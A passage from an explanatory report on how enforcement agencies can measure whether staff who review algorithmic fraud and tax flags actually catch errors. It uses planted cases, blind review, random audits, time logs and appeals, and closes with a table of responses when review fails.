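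If planted cases made up 2.9% of the 5,750 flags in the tax example, the team of ten reviewers would get about 167 a month, half of them wrong alerts. That is enough to judge the team as a whole, because if the reviewers really reject 80% of wrong alerts, the monthly result would usually fall between about 71% and 89%, and a drop to 60% would stand out. But each reviewer would see only 17 planted cases a month and would need about six months to reach 100. The figure of 100 comes from X-ray images, and more may be needed for tax files.

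Realistic test cases are also hard to find. Old audits that found nothing are the obvious source of wrong alerts, but an earlier reviewer thought each of those alerts worth escalating, so they are more convincing than the average wrong alert. The agency can add wrong alerts that are easier to spot by inserting an error, such as a misplaced comma in an amount. The score depends on the mix of easy and hard cases, so the mix should stay the same from month to month. Planted files also cannot test every part of a reviewer's work, because an invented business cannot answer a reviewer's letter.

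### A second reviewer who cannot see the score

The agency can also give a sample of files to a second reviewer and hide both the score and the first reviewer's decision. Comparing the two decisions shows how much the outcome depends on the reviewer, but high agreement does not mean that the decisions are accurate. Suppose that two reviewers are as accurate as those in the tax example, each escalating 90% of real violations and dismissing 80% of mistaken flags. If their errors are independent, they will agree on only about 70% of files, while two reviewers who approve everything will agree on all of them.

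If two reviewers disagree, someone still has to find out who was right, and even if they agree, both may be wrong. Michigan's investigators, for example, could have checked one another's fraud findings for years without noticing that their agency's method of averaging wages was faulty.

Blind review is more useful for measuring how the score influences reviewers. An agency could hide the score from some reviewers at random and compare decisions on the same planted alerts. If 80% of reviewers who cannot see the score reject a wrong alert, but only 60% of those who can see it do, showing the score is making the review worse. The comparison is fair only if the blind reviewers cannot infer the score in some other way, such as from the alert's place in the queue.

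### Investigating dismissed alerts at random

Only an investigation can show whether a reviewer wrongly dismissed a real case. An agency can select dismissed alerts at random and investigate them as if the reviewer had escalated them. The selection has to be random because results from files a supervisor finds interesting can't be generalized to the rest.

Suppose the agency investigates 300 dismissed alerts and finds no violations. The true rate need not be zero. If 1% of all dismissed alerts were violations, the chance that 300 random ones would include none is

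0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

The agency can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n checks with no violation.

If reviewers dismissed 100,000 alerts, an upper limit of one per cent could mean almost 1,000 missed violations. To lower that limit to 100, the agency would need to investigate 3,000 dismissed alerts without finding a single violation. Whether 1,000 missed violations would be tolerable depends on how serious they are. A tax authority might accept that many small underpayments, but an environmental agency could not accept that many leaking tanks.

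The calculation also assumes that an investigation always finds the violation. If investigations find only half of violations, 300 clean results put the upper limit on the true rate at about 2%, not 1%. People who hide income well may pass both the review and the investigation.

These checks also take investigators' time. In the tax example, 300 audits of escalated returns would find about 126 violators, while 300 audits of dismissed returns would find about six. To learn how well its reviewers were doing, the agency would miss roughly 120 violations it could have detected and audit about 294 compliant taxpayers whom reviewers had already cleared. A letter asking for one receipt would often be cheaper and less intrusive, though it would find fewer violations.

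An agency can reduce the work of checking dismissed alerts by sampling some more heavily than others. If reviewers record how sure they are, the agency might check one in ten doubtful dismissals and one in a hundred confident ones. Counting each violation found among the doubtful dismissals as ten, and each among the confident ones as a hundred, would give a fair estimate of the total number of violations dismissed. The agency would spend most of its effort where mistakes are likely, while still checking whether confident reviewers are right.

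### Cases the software never flagged

Random checks of unflagged cases test the software and the threshold more than the reviewers. They are the only test described here that can find violations nobody has suspected. They also give the agency training data that does not reflect past enforcement habits. The Securities and Exchange Commission lacked such data.

Random audits work badly when violations are rare. In the tax example, only about one unflagged return in 470 was a violation, so a sample of 300 would more often than not contain none. To find ten, the agency would have to audit about 4,700 returns, almost three times as many as it audits in total. Restaurant inspectors would learn far more from 300 random visits, because some violations are common in kitchens. A tax authority could spread its random audits over several years, but the software and taxpayers may change in that time,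 so the results might be out of date.

### Time logs and appeals

Time logs cost almost nothing and can show that careful review did not happen. If the ten reviewers closed all 5,750 flags in two six-hour days, they spent an average of 75 seconds on each, which is too short to read a tax file and check a receipt. A longer average is weak evidence of careful review, because a file can be open while the reviewer answers email. Once staff know that managers look at the log, they may wait before clicking. Records of which documents a reviewer opened are somewhat harder to fake.

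Appeals are a poor measure of whether review works because few people use them. Green points out that appeals put the burden on people already harmed by the decision, who may lack the money or knowledge to object. An appeal success rate would have excluded the fraud findings, about 44,000 of them, that Michigan's unemployment agency eventually reversed even though nobody had appealed them.

A failed appeal doesn't prove the decision was right. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban report that hearing officers in American benefits cases often defer to the algorithm. People also don't appeal when an agency fails to audit them, so appeals don't reveal violations that reviewers let go. Appeals are still worth reading individually, because a single well-argued one can expose a faulty rule.

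### What agencies do at present

The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment that the UK's data protection regulator published in March, refers to evidence of inconsistent human involvement. It cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they checked automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight.

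The organisations reported these figures themselves, and nobody measured whether the checks caught errors. SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* gives reason to doubt that they did, reporting the regulator's conclusion that many employers who automate hiring are likely to be making some decisions without meaningful human involvement. Neither source covers enforcement specifically, although the impact assessment notes that British public bodies had listed more than 100 algorithmic tools on a public register by November 2025, including some for tackling welfare fraud and choosing tax investigations.

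The regulator's audit guidance is more demanding. ICO's *Human review* tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it, set a sample size and an acceptable error rate for their tests, and report the results to senior management. It also suggests "mystery shopping" exercises with deliberately misleading information, which are similar to planted alerts. The guidance is not evidence that any organisation follows it.

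Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, writing in 2025 for the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, recommend that agencies track when staff change an automated decision, why, and for whom. If the override rate suddenly drops, they say, senior staff should find out why, because the software may have improved or reviewers may have stopped reading. They also want agencies to publish how a system performs for different groups of people. Their advice concerns public benefits, but these points are not specific to that field.

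The enforcement agencies discussed earlier offer no results comparable to those from the airport. Outside researchers produced most of the override figures. Michigan did publish the results of its re-examination, but only after it had accused tens of thousands of people through its software. Even at the airport, outside researchers helped establish what the planted images measured, and only long after such systems had become widespread.

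### Who sees the results, and what happens next

Reviewers should see their own results soon after each planted case, as airport screeners do, so they can learn from the feedback. Supervisors need to see patterns across the team. The results must also reach whoever sets the threshold and the budget, because reviewers cannot give themselves more time. Publishing the team's error rates would let outsiders judge the agency without revealing to evaders how the software chooses its targets.

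The agency should decide before the test what result would count as failure. Otherwise, managers who need the software to clear a backlog can explain away almost any result. If the review fails, the right response depends on why it failed.

| Result | Likely cause | Response | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch planted errors when given 30 minutes, but not at normal speed | Too many alerts | Raise the threshold or hire reviewers | Senior managers |
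| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error | A faulty rule or bad instructions | Suspend the rule, correct it and reopen affected cases | The rule's owner, at a supervisor's request |
| One reviewer does much worse than the others over hundreds of cases | Lack of skill or care | Training, then different work | Her supervisor |
| Reviewers with enough time do no better than a random draw | They have no evidence beyond the score | Give them new evidence, or withdraw the tool | The head of the agency |
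| Random checks find many violations among unflagged cases | The software looks for the wrong things | Rebuild it, and rely more on tips and random selection meanwhile | The model's developers and senior managers |

Raising the alert threshold is the quickest way to relieve overloaded reviewers, but it leaves more violations unflagged. Hiring more reviewers avoids that problem but costs money, and the agency may have bought the software to save money. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban advise agencies to include the cost of oversight when they first decide whether to adopt a system.

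An agency can withdraw a tool only if it can still work without it. The ICO suggests arranging a fallback in advance and agreeing how long it should last while developers fix the fault. Boston could drop its algorithms because its inspectors still knew how to work without them. An agency that has dismissed its experienced staff may have to keep a tool it knows is faulty.

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that a benefits agency consider presuming in the applicant's favour during periods when it cannot review automated decisions in time. An enforcement agency could similarly let unreviewed alerts expire, so that they no longer delay an honest taxpayer's refund indefinitely. Some violators would escape, so the agency might exempt alerts about serious danger.
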